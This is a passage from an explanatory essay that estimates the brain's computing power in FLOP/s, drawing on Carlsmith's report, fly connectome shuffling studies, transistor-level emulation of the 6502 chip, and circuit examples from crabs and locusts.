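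### What learning adds

A machine that keeps learning also has to change its stored numbers. Carlsmith lists rough costs for several models of how the brain might do this:

- Hebbian rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Updating all 10^10 connections of the middle budget at every step would add 3 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The total would still be below 10^13.
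- Gradient descent roughly doubles the cost of running the network, which gives 5 × 10^12.
- Benna and Fusi's 2016 model gives each synapse several hidden variables that change at different speeds, which may help it learn new things without losing old ones. Carlsmith's very uncertain range is 2 to 30 times the cost of a simpler model, and a factor of 30 would give 7.5 × 10^13.

Energy use suggests that the factor for learning is small. Lennie estimated that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy, so learning must use less than half. But this limits the computation needed for learning only if computation scales with energy use, which it may not.

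Slow changes should add very little computation. Dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appear and disappear throughout life. Carlsmith cites a study of adult mice in which 3% to 5% of spines disappeared and formed over two weeks. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* mentions turnover of up to 15% per day in the sensory cortex of rodents. Even if 15% of 10^14 synapses changed every day, that would be about 1.7 × 10^8 changes per second. At 1,000 FLOPs each, these changes would take 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than 2% of 10^13.

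Carlsmith warns that even if a synapse rarely changes, it may require frequent calculations, because it might have to constantly track recent activity to determine whether to change. Some learning also depends on whether two spikes arrive a few milliseconds apart, and in which order. A model that averages thousands of neurons over 10 milliseconds loses this information, so it would have to learn in another way.

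### Shuffling a fly's connections

Researchers have mapped nearly every connection in a fruit fly's brain, so they can test whether it matters which neurons connect to which. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues built a spiking model of the fly's brain, taking the connection strengths from such a map and fixing the other parameters in advance. Their model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions, according to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which extends the approach to 172,433 neurons. Also in 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system, taking the connections from a map and training the remaining parameters on a visual task.

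These models support using simple neurons, but they include every neuron, and their success doesn't show that the exact wiring was necessary. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026) mentions a model in which a nematode worm's wiring, with trained inputs and outputs, makes a simulated fly walk realistically.

A better test is to shuffle the connections and see what gets worse. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2019) describes a simulation of over 20,000 fly neurons that was more stable and had more varied firing than a randomly wired version. But random wiring also changes how many partners each neuron has. A stricter shuffle keeps each neuron's number of partners and changes which neurons they are. Even this can alter other things, such as the length of the connections, which *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation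 in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) controls for separately.

Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, compared the wiring of a fly larva's brain with 1,000 strict shuffles of it. Shuffling hardly changed the network's overall properties. For example, one measure of how strongly the network amplifies its input was 1.325 for the real wiring and averaged 1.309 for the shuffles. But shuffling greatly changed where activity went. When only a few inputs were active, activity stayed within a fifth of the network in the real wiring but spread to two thirds of it in the shuffled versions.

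This difference remained when Therianos shuffled connections only within cell classes, which kept the number of connections from each class to every other class the same. A coarse model does something close to this when it treats each class as one population, so the result suggests that such a model would send activity to the wrong places. The network is very simple and has no spikes, and Therianos makes no claim about activity in a living larva.

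Tests on particular tasks give mixed results:

- **Walking.** In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, shuffled networks still produced a leg rhythm. They were worse at relaxing one muscle while the opposing muscle contracts. An index of this coordination was 0.48 and 0.38 for two real wiring maps and below zero for every shuffled network.
- **Keeping a heading.** *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes an earlier study by Yad, who trained a model of the fly's 434-neuron compass circuit. The real wiring held a heading more accurately than 29 of 30 random networks but only 24 of 30 strict shuffles, which could easily be chance. In one test of keeping track of turns, all 30 strict shuffles did better than the real wiring.
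- **Learning.** *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) models the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre. In one version, a certain subtype makes up only 2% to 8% of the active cells, and the real wiring always wins. When the share is 34% to 50%, closer to what imaging suggests, the shuffled networks win. But there the model with real wiring hardly learns at all, which probably means that the model is wrong.

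Rhythms and general activity levels seem to persist when connections are shuffled, but sending signals to the right place often depends on the exact connections. A machine needs both to match a brain's task performance.

### From flies to the human cortex

Fly brains are hard to model by averaging over populations of neurons. An adult fly's brain has about 135,000 neurons, so populations of 10,000 would divide it into about 14 units. Some fly neurons also have unique functions. In the larva, a single neuron on each side provides feedback inhibition to the cells that store associations in that side's mushroom body. The human cortex has far more neurons, and many of them may have nearly the same function, so the need for exact wiring in a fly doesn't rule out averaging in a person.

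The shuffled networks that do well aren't strong evidence for a coarse human model either. They keep every neuron and every connection strength, while a coarse model discards most of them. Walking, feeding and grooming also require little learning, whereas reviewing a paper or writing code relies on years of it. None of these experiments tests whether a network still contains something a particular animal learned. Testing this in the cortex would require a connection map and activity recordings from the same animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe such datasets as exceptionally rare.

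## Compare with computers: transistor counts and the cost of emulation

Nobody can directly check whether counting neurons and synapses overestimates the brain's computing power, because the true figure is unknown. Engineers do know how many FLOP/s a computer chip can perform, so Carlsmith imagines applying the mechanistic method to a chip that nobody understands. A researcher would probably assign FLOP/s to the chip's smallest parts, and the total would be far above what the chip can perform. The brain estimate could be too high for the same reason.

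### Counting a chip's transistors

Carlsmith's example is the V100 graphics processor. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second to keep them in step. Budgeting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives:

2 × 10^10 transistors × 10^9 ticks per second × 1 FLOP = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The V100 can perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Modelling the physics inside each transistor would raise the estimate further.

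At 10^14 FLOP/s, the chip completes about 100,000 FLOPs per clock tick. It has 2 × 10^10 transistors, so the factor is 200,000 transistors for each FLOP completed per tick.

Some of the 200,000 transistors do the arithmetic itself. A circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry can consist of nine simple logic gates with four transistors each, or 36 transistors. Multiplying two 24-digit binary numbers by the method taught in school means adding up 24 × 24 = 576 one-digit products. A simple multiplier therefore needs roughly 20,000 transistors to perform one FLOP per tick.

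Most of the others do jobs that a FLOP count leaves out:

- Memory cells hold numbers until the arithmetic circuits need them. A cell in fast on-chip memory usually takes six transistors to store one bit, and most cells don't change on a given tick.
- Control circuits decode instructions, schedule work and move numbers around the chip.
- Circuits for operations that the current program doesn't use sit idle.

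A more careful researcher might count only the transistors that switch. If 1% of the transistors switched on each tick, the estimate would fall to 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 2,000 times too high instead of 200,000.

The synaptic half of the 10^13 estimate already includes this correction, because it counts an operation only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith's transistor count is most like the brain estimate that assumes every synapse is updated every millisecond, which gives 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. So part of the V100's factor of 200,000 comes from an error that isn't in the 10^13 estimate.

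The factor is also very different for other chips. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The chip has 3,510 transistors of the kind it analysed and runs at about 1 MHz, or a million ticks per second. One operation per transistor per tick gives 3.5 × 10^9 operations per second. If a typical instruction takes three ticks, the chip executes about 330,000 instructions per second, so the transistor-based figure is about 10,000 times too high.

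But the 6502 has no circuits for floating point arithmetic, so a program must build each FLOP from simpler instructions. If that takes 1,000 ticks, the chip performs 1,000 FLOP/s and the count is 3.5 million times too high. The two calculations use the same number of transistors and differ only in the unit of useful work. Designers can also change the factor by replacing circuits for long numbers with more circuits for short ones, which raises a chip's FLOP/s without adding transistors.

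Carlsmith doesn't say how far a count of synapses and spikes might overshoot. Without knowing how a V100 processes information, he sees no clear way to adjust the method so that it gives 10^14 instead of 2 × 10^19.

### Simulating every switch

A transistor count gives only an estimate of the computation a simulation would need, but programmers have also built working simulations of the 6502's transistors. The Visual6502 project removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the transistors and the connections between them. Its simulators treat each transistor as a switch and compute which wires the closed switches connect.

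Michael Steil and collaborators rewrote the simulator in C. According to Visual6502wiki, their version ran at about 1 kHz, a thousand times slower than the original chip. It took about ten seconds to display the opening message of the Commodore 64's BASIC, even though it skipped the memory test.

Carlsmith estimates that the computer running the simulation had a clock speed of about 1 GHz, so it used 10^9 / 10^3 = 10^6 of its own clock cycles to simulate one cycle of the 6502. This ratio is an emulation overhead, the factor by which the computation needed to imitate a machine exceeds the machine's own.

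The same simulation gives a much larger overhead if you compare the computers' total computing power instead of their clock speeds. Visual6502wiki describes the newer computer as perhaps two million times faster than the 6502. If that is right, and the simulation ran a thousand times slower than the original chip, the overhead was 2 × 10^9. Carlsmith's figure ignores that a modern processor does much more in each cycle than a 6502, for example by working on longer numbers and executing several instructions at once.

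Better software can reduce the overhead. In *perfect6502*, Steil describes a highly optimised version that ran on a high-end processor from 2014 at 1/150 of the speed of a 1 MHz 6502. If that processor ran at 3 GHz, it used about 450,000 cycles for each cycle of the 6502.

Even this is far more than one operation per transistor. The chip has 3,510 transistors, so 450,000 cycles is about 130 per transistor, and Carlsmith's figure of 10^6 is about 280. Part of the reason is that switching one transistor can change which wires connect, which can affect other transistors before the circuit settles. One operation per transistor is therefore too low an estimate for simulating the chip's circuit, although it is too high for doing the chip's job.

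The simulation also leaves out lower levels. A contributor to the forum thread *Transistor level emulation* explains that Visual6502 doesn't implement analog behaviour, meaning effects that depend on exact voltages. The contributor doubts that simulating the whole chip in such detail would be useful, and suggests finding where the detail matters and simulating only that part. A coarse brain model could likewise add detail only where fine timing matters, as it does when an owl locates a sound.

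### Emulating instructions instead

An emulator that works at the level of instructions doesn't simulate transistors at all. It stores the contents of the chip's memory and registers (its few internal storage slots) as ordinary numbers. To imitate an addition, it does the following:

1. Read the next instruction from memory and look up what it does.
2. Add the two numbers.
3. Update the status bits, which record facts such as whether the result was zero.
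4. Move on to the next instruction.

If emulating an instruction takes 50 cycles on the newer computer and the 6502 executes it in three, the emulator needs about 17 cycles for each cycle of the 6502. The 50 is illustrative, but with any number near it, the emulator would need tens of thousands of times fewer cycles than a simulation that needs 10^6.

| Way of modelling the 6502 | Cycles used per cycle of the 6502 |
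|---|---|
| Every transistor, in Carlsmith's example | 10^6 |
| Every transistor, in Steil's optimised version (assuming 3 GHz) | about 450,000 |
| Instructions (illustrative) | about 17 |

Both kinds of model can run the same programs, but they need different amounts of computation because they represent different intermediate steps. Emulating a 6502 therefore has no single overhead.

You can sometimes save even more computation by ignoring the instructions. A simple program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 executes thousands of instructions, while the formula 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 gives the same answer in three operations. This shortcut is allowed if the goal is only to match task performance. But the formula is a different method, so the number of operations it uses is little guide to how many the original program needs. Carlsmith mainly has in mind simplified versions of the brain's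 own method, though he admits that the line between simplifying a method and replacing it is blurry.

Someone also has to find a level of description that takes less computation to emulate, and check that the emulation is accurate. Programmers can write an instruction-level emulator because they know what each instruction does. Steil recommends running such emulators side by side with his slower transistor simulation to find their mistakes.

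Brain modellers might need something similar. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, thought that exploring the brain's underlying mechanisms might eventually show what can be simplified. On this view, the final model could need little computing power even if the research leading to it requires very detailed models.

### Neuroscience methods applied to the 6502

Jonas and Kording tested whether common neuroscience methods could reveal how the 6502 works. They had the complete wiring diagram, could record every transistor and could repeat any experiment. They simulated ten seconds of the chip starting each of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

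Textbooks explain the chip well. It reads an instruction, decodes it, changes the contents of its registers or memory, and repeats. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their analyses would lead to a similar explanation. One standard they discuss is that you understand a part if you can describe its inputs, outputs and function well enough to replace it with an artificial one. A coarse brain model needs the same kind of description for each group of neurons it replaces.

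They first disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each of the three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. The transistors needed for only one game belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, so a researcher who concluded that some were specialised for Donkey Kong would be wrong.

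The experiment doesn't show that the 1,565 transistors are unnecessary. It removed them one at a time and tested only whether three games started, so the chip might not work with all of them removed, and other programs might need them. Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. A few people are born without one, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence. He doesn't cut his estimate by 80%, because other tasks, perhaps including neurosurgery and calligraphy, may depend on the cerebellum, and because it accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass.

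Jonas and Kording next looked for transistors whose activity changed with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. They found a few with a strong relationship, much like neurons that respond to a particular stimulus. None of the five they present had a direct role in setting the brightness.

They also averaged activity within regions of the chip, as some brain recordings do. The averages had rhythms that differed between regions and looked quite like real brain signals. But the rhythms were side effects of the computation and revealed little about how information moved through the chip.

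Granger causality, a statistical test of whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another, did slightly better. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register where the chip collects results. However, it missed the influence in the opposite direction in Pitfall, and it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

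Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Some of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These variables are real and important, but they aren't enough to run a game. A model with only the clock and the read-write signal would show when the chip was writing to memory, but not what it was writing.

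This last result suggests that a coarse model built from the main dimensions of neural activity could leave out most of what the system computes, even if those dimensions have a clear meaning. However, the six-signal analysis covered only the first 100,000 time steps of each game, and the method could find only linear relationships. Analyzing a richer set of programs with a better method might have revealed more.

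The experiment is ambiguous evidence about the brain's FLOP/s. The methods failed to find a level of description at which the 6502 takes little compute to emulate, so neuroscientists could have missed a similar level in the brain. But the methods also produced regional averages and simple signals that looked meaningful and would have made poor replacements for the chip. Simulating every transistor took a lot of compute, but it worked without requiring anyone to know what the circuits were for.

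Jonas and Kording say we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, because neurons are slower and more varied than transistors, and brains do far more in parallel. They also point out that the chip should have been easier to analyse than a brain, because it is small, has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time. They think it would have helped to make the chip repeat a single operation, or to know in advance that it contained adders. Neuroscientists would need similar clues about which modules to look for in a brain.

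### Engineers design levels on purpose

One objection to the comparison is that computers can be simulated at a higher level with little computation because engineers designed them that way. The voltage on a wire can vary continuously, but a logic gate treats everything above a threshold as 1 and everything below it as 0. If a voltage is slightly low, the next gate still reads it as 1 and produces a full-strength output. Small errors disappear at each step, so programmers can ignore them.

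Rosa Cao, another of the experts Carlsmith consulted, told him that digital computers are fast and reliable because they disregard much of what physically happens inside them. Carlsmith cites her remarks in discussing the possibility that the brain relies on complex biochemical interactions that are easy for it to carry out but take a great deal of computation to simulate. If the brain uses details that a chip's designers would suppress, a higher-level model will leave them out.

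De Schutter made the related point that "evolution works by adding complexity, rather than by simplification", according to the notes of his conversation with Carlsmith. There was no selection pressure for a brain that could be modelled without its neurons.

The objection is strong, but it doesn't rule out useful higher-level descriptions. Nobody designed air, yet you can predict its pressure from its temperature and density without following each molecule. This works because the molecules are nearly interchangeable and constantly collide. Schwalger and colleagues' population equations rely on a similar uniformity among neurons, which trained circuits may lack.

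A higher level can completely replace a lower one only if its present state and inputs determine what it does next. The 6502's instructions meet this condition almost perfectly. If two 6502 chips have the same register and memory contents and are about to execute the same instruction, they will normally produce the same result even if their voltages differ.

Similarly, a coarse brain model requires that firing patterns with the same population averages lead to the same averages a moment later, apart from noise that doesn't matter to the task. If they reliably lead to different averages, the model needs more variables. Engineers can design a system to guarantee this condition, but in a brain researchers have to test whether it holds for each population.

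### Simple descriptions of real circuits

Carlsmith gives two examples of nervous systems that seem to have a useful description above the level of cell biology. The first is a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Researchers think physical processes in its dendrites and cell body compute a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A program could do this arithmetic directly.

Suppose the arithmetic takes 15 operations, ten of them for the logarithm, and the program repeats it 100 times per second. That is 1,500 FLOP/s, 800 times less than the 1.2 million FLOP/s needed for a Hodgkin–Huxley model of one neuron. But it is still more than the average of 200 FLOP/s per neuron that the two sums behind the 10^13 FLOP/s estimate together allow. The locust neuron is good evidence that a program can skip detailed biophysics, but it doesn't show how to get below 10^13 FLOP/s.

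The other example is a group of about 30 neurons that produces rhythmic muscle movements in the stomachs of crabs and related animals. Carlsmith thinks a program might be able to generate the rhythm without modelling neurons. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and neuron properties could produce similar rhythms.

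Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biophysical mechanisms also help it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most computational models can't reproduce. A model that only generated the rhythm would leave out these transitions, even though such a model looks as if it could ignore the details below its level of description.

Both circuits may also be unusually easy to simplify, since researchers report the cases where simple models work. Carlsmith's less worrying explanation for such successes is that scientists can more easily identify and measure the inputs and outputs of circuits close to the senses and muscles. Even so, two small circuits are weak evidence about the human cortex.

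### Is a neuron like a transistor?

The transistor count is a good comparison only if neurons are to the brain roughly what transistors are to a chip. A transistor in the 6502 has three terminals, while a neuron has thousands of synapses whose strengths can change with experience. A neuron might be closer to an adder or an even larger module. If so, an estimate based on neurons already leaves out the brain's equivalent of transistors.

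Carlsmith notes that the brain also has parts smaller than neurons, such as ion channels and other proteins. He gives a very loose figure of 10^24 FLOP/s for running a detailed biophysical model of every neuron. Replacing each of those models with a ReLU lowers the figure for firing to 10^13 FLOP/s, a reduction by a factor of 10^11. This is much larger than the V100's reduction from 2 × 10^19 to 10^14. The simplification may have removed all the unnecessary detail, or even too much.

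There are some reasons to think simple models of neurons are enough. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that it is hard to name any function that benefits from using the Hodgkin–Huxley model as a building block instead of something simpler. Two other experts said that neurons probably did very simple jobs early in evolution, that evolution then mostly adjusted and recombined these simple parts, and that neurons in the human brain don't seem very different from those in much simpler animals.

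If they are right, the brain's abilities come mainly from how its neurons connect. This supports assigning little computation to each neuron, but it doesn't show that a model can merge neurons. In a chip, simple gates form adders, and a program can replace an adder with one addition. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows what the brain's corresponding modules are, or whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise the brain.

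A spike resembles a digital signal, because a neuron either fires or doesn't. This makes the neuron a more natural place to draw a boundary than an arbitrary group of neurons, although signals between neurons aren't entirely digital. Carlsmith lists evidence that the height and duration of a spike can affect how much neurotransmitter a synapse releases. Some neurons in early sensory systems and in invertebrates also release neurotransmitter continuously, in amounts that depend on their voltage. Most of the studies he looked at showed that researchers could produce such effects in isolated tissue, not that the effects are widespread and matter to an animal's behaviour.

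### Why the chip factors don't give a brain estimate

Dividing 10^13 by the V100's factor of 200,000 would give 5 × 10^7 FLOP/s for the brain, enough for one operation per neuron every 33 minutes. This is a tenth of the compute used by the model with 100 brain regions, which can't do anything like the brain's range of tasks. Dividing by the 6502's emulation overhead of 10^6 would give only 10^7 FLOP/s. Multiplying the two factors would be worse, because both measure the extra computation from working at too low a level.

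The V100's factor reflects how its designers divided transistors between arithmetic, memory and control, and the 6502's overhead depends on the software and on how you compare the two computers, so neither factor describes the brain. A brain estimate would need its own factor, which we could find only if we knew which neural details a working model can leave out.

A simple count of the brain's parts could also underestimate its computing power if the brain relies on many operations that need fewer parts in a physical system than in a digital computer. For example, two electric currents add up when they meet in a wire, so an analog circuit can add them with the wire alone. A digital circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers needs 288 transistors if it uses eight of the 36-transistor adders described above.

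Choosing too high a level can also make the estimate too low. Suppose a researcher divides the V100 into 100 large blocks and budgets 50 FLOPs per block per tick, the same number of local operations that the region model gives each variable. The total is 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a twentieth of what the chip can perform. The block count is correct, but the researcher chose the budget of 50 FLOPs without knowing how much work each block does.

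Watching the signals that enter and leave a block wouldn't necessarily reveal how much computation happens inside it. Carlsmith gives the example of RSA-240, a product of two primes that is about 800 bits long. The primes together take up about as many bits as the product, but finding them took roughly 900 years of processor time at 2.1 GHz, or about 6 × 10^19 clock cycles. He doesn't think that neurons factor large numbers, and he suspects that their limited inputs and outputs are some evidence of how much they compute. But he knows of no reliable way to turn those limits into FLOP/s, and the same problem applies to a population whose inputs and outputs are a few average firing rates.

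## Decide which biological constraints a machine need not copy

Another way to find unnecessary computation in the brain is to look for activity that may exist only because the brain had to evolve, grow from a single cell and run on food. A machine could leave that activity out.

Carlsmith lists the limits evolution worked under: the brain's volume, its energy use, the need to grow and maintain itself, the size of the genome, slow and unreliable parts, and no chance to redesign the system from scratch. He suggests that if we understood the brain's overall organisation, much of what it does might be easy for computers. But he doesn't estimate how much computation each limit added, and some probably reduced it.

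### What each constraint could add

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg (2016) points out in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* that even cooling it is difficult, because the blood that carries heat away arrives at body temperature. Tight limits on energy and volume should favour a brain that does little unnecessary work. A machine without those limits could do more computation than a brain, but that is no reason to think it could manage with less.

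The need to save energy could lead the brain to use more neurons than a computation requires. Suppose a circuit has to represent one of 1,024 possibilities. Ten neurons are enough if each can be on or off, and on average five of them are on. The circuit could instead have 1,024 neurons, one for each possibility, and turn on only one. That takes a fifth of the spikes but about 100 times as many neurons. Sandberg thinks the brain probably does rely on sparse activity, because it doesn't have enough energy for more than 1% of its neurons to fire at once. A computer that updates every neuron at every step would do less work with the ten-neuron version. Quiet neurons also use energy, though. Maintaining neurons' resting voltages takes 28% of the brain's energy, while spikes take about 13%, so there is a limit to how many neurons the brain can add to save spikes.

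Slow parts don't add operations by themselves, since 1,000 slow adders perform as many additions per second as one adder that is 1,000 times faster. They matter when the cheapest method has many steps in sequence. To find a name in a sorted list of a million, you can compare it with the middle entry, discard half the list, and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons. At 10 milliseconds each, that is a fifth of a second, which may be too long for an animal in danger. Comparing the name with every entry at once takes a single step but 50,000 times as many comparisons. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that neurons' low speed and accuracy rule out some solutions that are easy for computers. It is unclear how many of the brain's tasks have a shortcut like this, however, and recognising a face isn't much like searching a sorted list. (Unreliable parts also force the brain to average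 over neurons, but noise reduction alone wasn't enough to get below 10^13 FLOP/s.)

The genome is far too small to specify the brain's wiring. It has about 3 × 10^9 letters at two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador put its maximum capacity at about one gigabyte, and Moravec made the same argument with a figure of 10^10 bits. Picking one target out of 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10^14 synapses would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Genes must therefore supply general rules, such as which types of cell connect, while chance and experience determine the rest. This may have led to repeated, general-purpose circuits in places where a custom design would be smaller.

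An engineer can store a custom design for every part of a machine, but has to find those designs first. In practice, AI developers also write a fairly short program and let training set the connection strengths. The size of the genome is evidence about how the brain gets its details, but not about how many of them it uses after learning.

Growth and repair require a lot of chemistry, but most of it isn't counted in the 10^13 FLOP/s estimate, so leaving that part out of a machine doesn't lower the estimate. The same is true of Moravec's example of a design that animals can't change, cells passing messages by releasing chemicals that act on other cells' membranes. He called this method very primitive and said it exists even in simple bacteria. Carlsmith's low estimate already replaces it with a single addition.

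Sandberg gives a more dramatic example: adding up a list of 1,000 numbers takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. A brain running at 10^13 FLOP/s would perform 3.6 × 10^16 operations in that hour, but the sum needs only 999 additions. He concludes that the brain's computation proves only that a system at least that efficient can exist, and that other systems might do the same mental tasks with far less computation. But arithmetic is an easy case, because brains didn't evolve to do it. A machine that matches the brain also has to do the things brains are good at, and the FLOP/s it needs depends on the most demanding of them.

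### Replacing a stomach rhythm with a timer

The crustacean stomach circuit is a better test because it evolved to produce rhythms. One of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, has three bursts of activity that always come in the same order and repeat about every 1.5 seconds in lobsters.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, tested how precisely the circuit's settings must be tuned. Their model had three neurons, each with eight types of electrical current, connected by seven synapses. Combining five or six versions of each neuron with five or six strengths for each synapse gave 20,250,000 circuits. About 20% of these produced the three bursts in the right order. Only 2.2% of all the circuits also matched recordings from 99 lobsters on all 15 measured features, such as the length of each burst.

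The 2.2% still amounted to 452,516 circuits, which had very little in common. Every combination of neurons appeared among them, and all but one of the synapses took every strength tested, from absent to extremely strong. The exception, a synapse between two of the burst-producing cells, was almost always weak. So a machine doesn't need to copy one animal's settings exactly, but it does need one of the small share of combinations that work.

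Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulated circuits is an adequate way to find out how real circuits vary. The database study also never removed a neuron, so it supports being less exact about a circuit's settings but doesn't show that its parts can be skipped.

A simple timer might be able to replace the three neurons. It would advance a clock every 10 milliseconds, reset it at the end of each cycle, and compare it with the start and end times of the three bursts. That takes about eight operations per step, or 800 FLOP/s. Three Hodgkin–Huxley neurons would take 3.6 million FLOP/s, so the timer seems to reduce the computation by a factor of about 4,500.

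The two sums behind the 10^13 FLOP/s estimate allow an average of 200 FLOP/s per neuron. The pyloric rhythm involves about a dozen neurons, so the allowance for the whole circuit is only 2,400 FLOP/s. The timer reduces that by only a factor of three, and a small artificial network would exceed it. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes simple recurrent networks with 15 parameters that produce pyloric rhythms. With three units, 25 operations per unit and 100 steps per second, a network like that takes 7,500 FLOP/s.

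### Marder's objection

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), Marder says she thinks smooth transitions, such as speeding up from a slow walk to a fast one, are central to understanding brains, and that most models miss them. She doesn't think the pyloric rhythm itself is the interesting part. She says that by 1980 researchers had a wiring diagram and a fairly good idea of how the rhythm worked.

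Marder gives the example of a neuron with eight types of ion channel. Imitating it with a model that has only three produces bifurcations, points where a small change in conditions makes the behaviour jump. One hypothesis is that neurons have many channels with overlapping functions because the overlap prevents such jumps. Marder thinks that averaging this complexity away loses the smooth transitions, so a model animal might collapse when it starts to run.

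The timer avoids some of these problems because it doesn't use ion channels. You can speed it up gradually by changing how far the clock advances at each step, and the bursts stay in order. Some biological detail may also solve problems that only biological parts have. When a crab warms by 15°C, its pyloric rhythm becomes two to three times faster but keeps the same pattern. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* reproduces this in a model, which required choosing 31 conductances and 24 temperature factors that worked together. A timer on a chip can keep its pattern without these parameters.

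But the real circuit also responds to about 30 neuromodulators, chemicals that change how its neurons behave. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that far fewer of their circuits might pass if they had to work under many different modulators. Suppose each of the timer's seven settings (the length of the cycle and six start and end times) is a weighted sum of 30 concentrations. Updating all seven takes 420 operations, and doing so ten times per second brings the timer's total to 5,000 FLOP/s, twice the allowance for the neurons it replaces. The comparison is a little unfair, since the neurons' 2,400 FLOP/s doesn't include neuromodulators either, and the real effects may not be weighted sums. Still, most of the saving could disappear once the timer has to reproduce more of what the circuit does.

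Marder argues more broadly that you can't judge a simplification until you know what the circuit has to do. She studies a small motor system because she can tell when it is working. For most of the brain, nobody can yet write a specification like the timer's.

### Multiplication in a locust's visual system

The locust neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions has a more mathematical job. It responds to objects that are getting closer, and its firing rate f depends on how large the object looks (the angle θ) and how fast that angle is growing (θ′). *Memristor-based biomimetic compound eye for real-time collision detection* gives the formula:

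f = θ′ × e^(−αθ)

The constant α sets how strongly a large image suppresses the response. A neuron can add and subtract inputs fairly easily, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If excitation supplies log θ′ and inhibition supplies αθ, the neuron can subtract one from the other and then apply an exponential:

e^(log θ′ − αθ) = θ′ × e^(−αθ)

Firing that follows this formula gives the locust a useful signal, because it peaks when the object fills a fixed angle of the locust's view, whatever the object's size and speed. An object of half-width l approaching at speed v, with τ seconds left before impact, fills an angle θ = 2 arctan(l/(vτ)). Setting the rate of change of f to zero shows that firing peaks when τ = αl/v, so the angle at the peak is θ = 2 arctan(1/α). With α = 4.7, this angle is 24 degrees.

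Engineers have used related models to help robots avoid collisions. But as with the stomach circuit, the formula's 1,500 FLOP/s is no lower than the 10^13 FLOP/s estimate would imply.

That figure also leaves out the computation needed to find θ and θ′. If that takes ten operations for each of 5,000 facets in the eye, 100 times per second, the total is 5 million FLOP/s, over 3,000 times as much as the formula. Researchers disagree about how much of the multiplication happens inside the neuron. *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* argues that it emerges from the network that supplies the neuron's input, while *Pre-synaptic Muscarinic Excitation Enhances the Discrimination of Looming Stimuli in a Collision-Detection Neuron* attributes the tuning partly to active currents in the neuron's dendrites. If most of the multiplication happens in that network,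 replacing one neuron with a formula leaves out most of the computation.

### Leaving out whole parts

A machine might also do without entire regions of the brain. The obvious candidate is the cerebellum. How much you would save depends on what you count, because it has 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and it uses less than 10% of the energy. Most of its neurons are tiny granule cells with comparatively few synapses each. The table assumes that it has 10% of the brain's synapses, which is a guess:

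| | Whole brain (FLOP/s) | Without the cerebellum (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Updating neurons | 10^13 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Spikes at synapses | 10^13 | 9 × 10^12 |
| Total | 2 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^13 |

The neuron budget falls fivefold, but the total falls by less than half. An estimate based on energy would fall by about a tenth.

Reports conflict on how well people born without a cerebellum function. Carlsmith cites the National Organization for Rare Disorders, which mentions people with no symptoms and normal mental abilities, but he adds that other researchers dispute those cases. Many people with the condition have trouble controlling their movements, and some have severe cognitive impairments.

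People can also live with only half their cortex working. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere to stop severe seizures. In 2004, Pulsifer and colleagues reported on 71 such patients. They could measure the change in IQ for 53 of them, and it was less than 15 points in 34. Patients can usually walk and talk afterwards, but they have poor control of the opposite hand and lose half their field of view. Stable IQ is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a hemisphere that causes constant seizures may have contributed little before the operation.

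In both groups, the rest of the brain may have taken over some of the missing part's work, especially if the loss came early in life. That suggests the brain has spare capacity, but a machine might need the same capacity to compensate in the same way. Losing neurons throughout the cortex seems more harmful. Carlsmith mentions a study that found far fewer neurons in the cortex and hippocampus of people with dementia from Alzheimer's disease, but no such loss in people who had the disease without symptoms.

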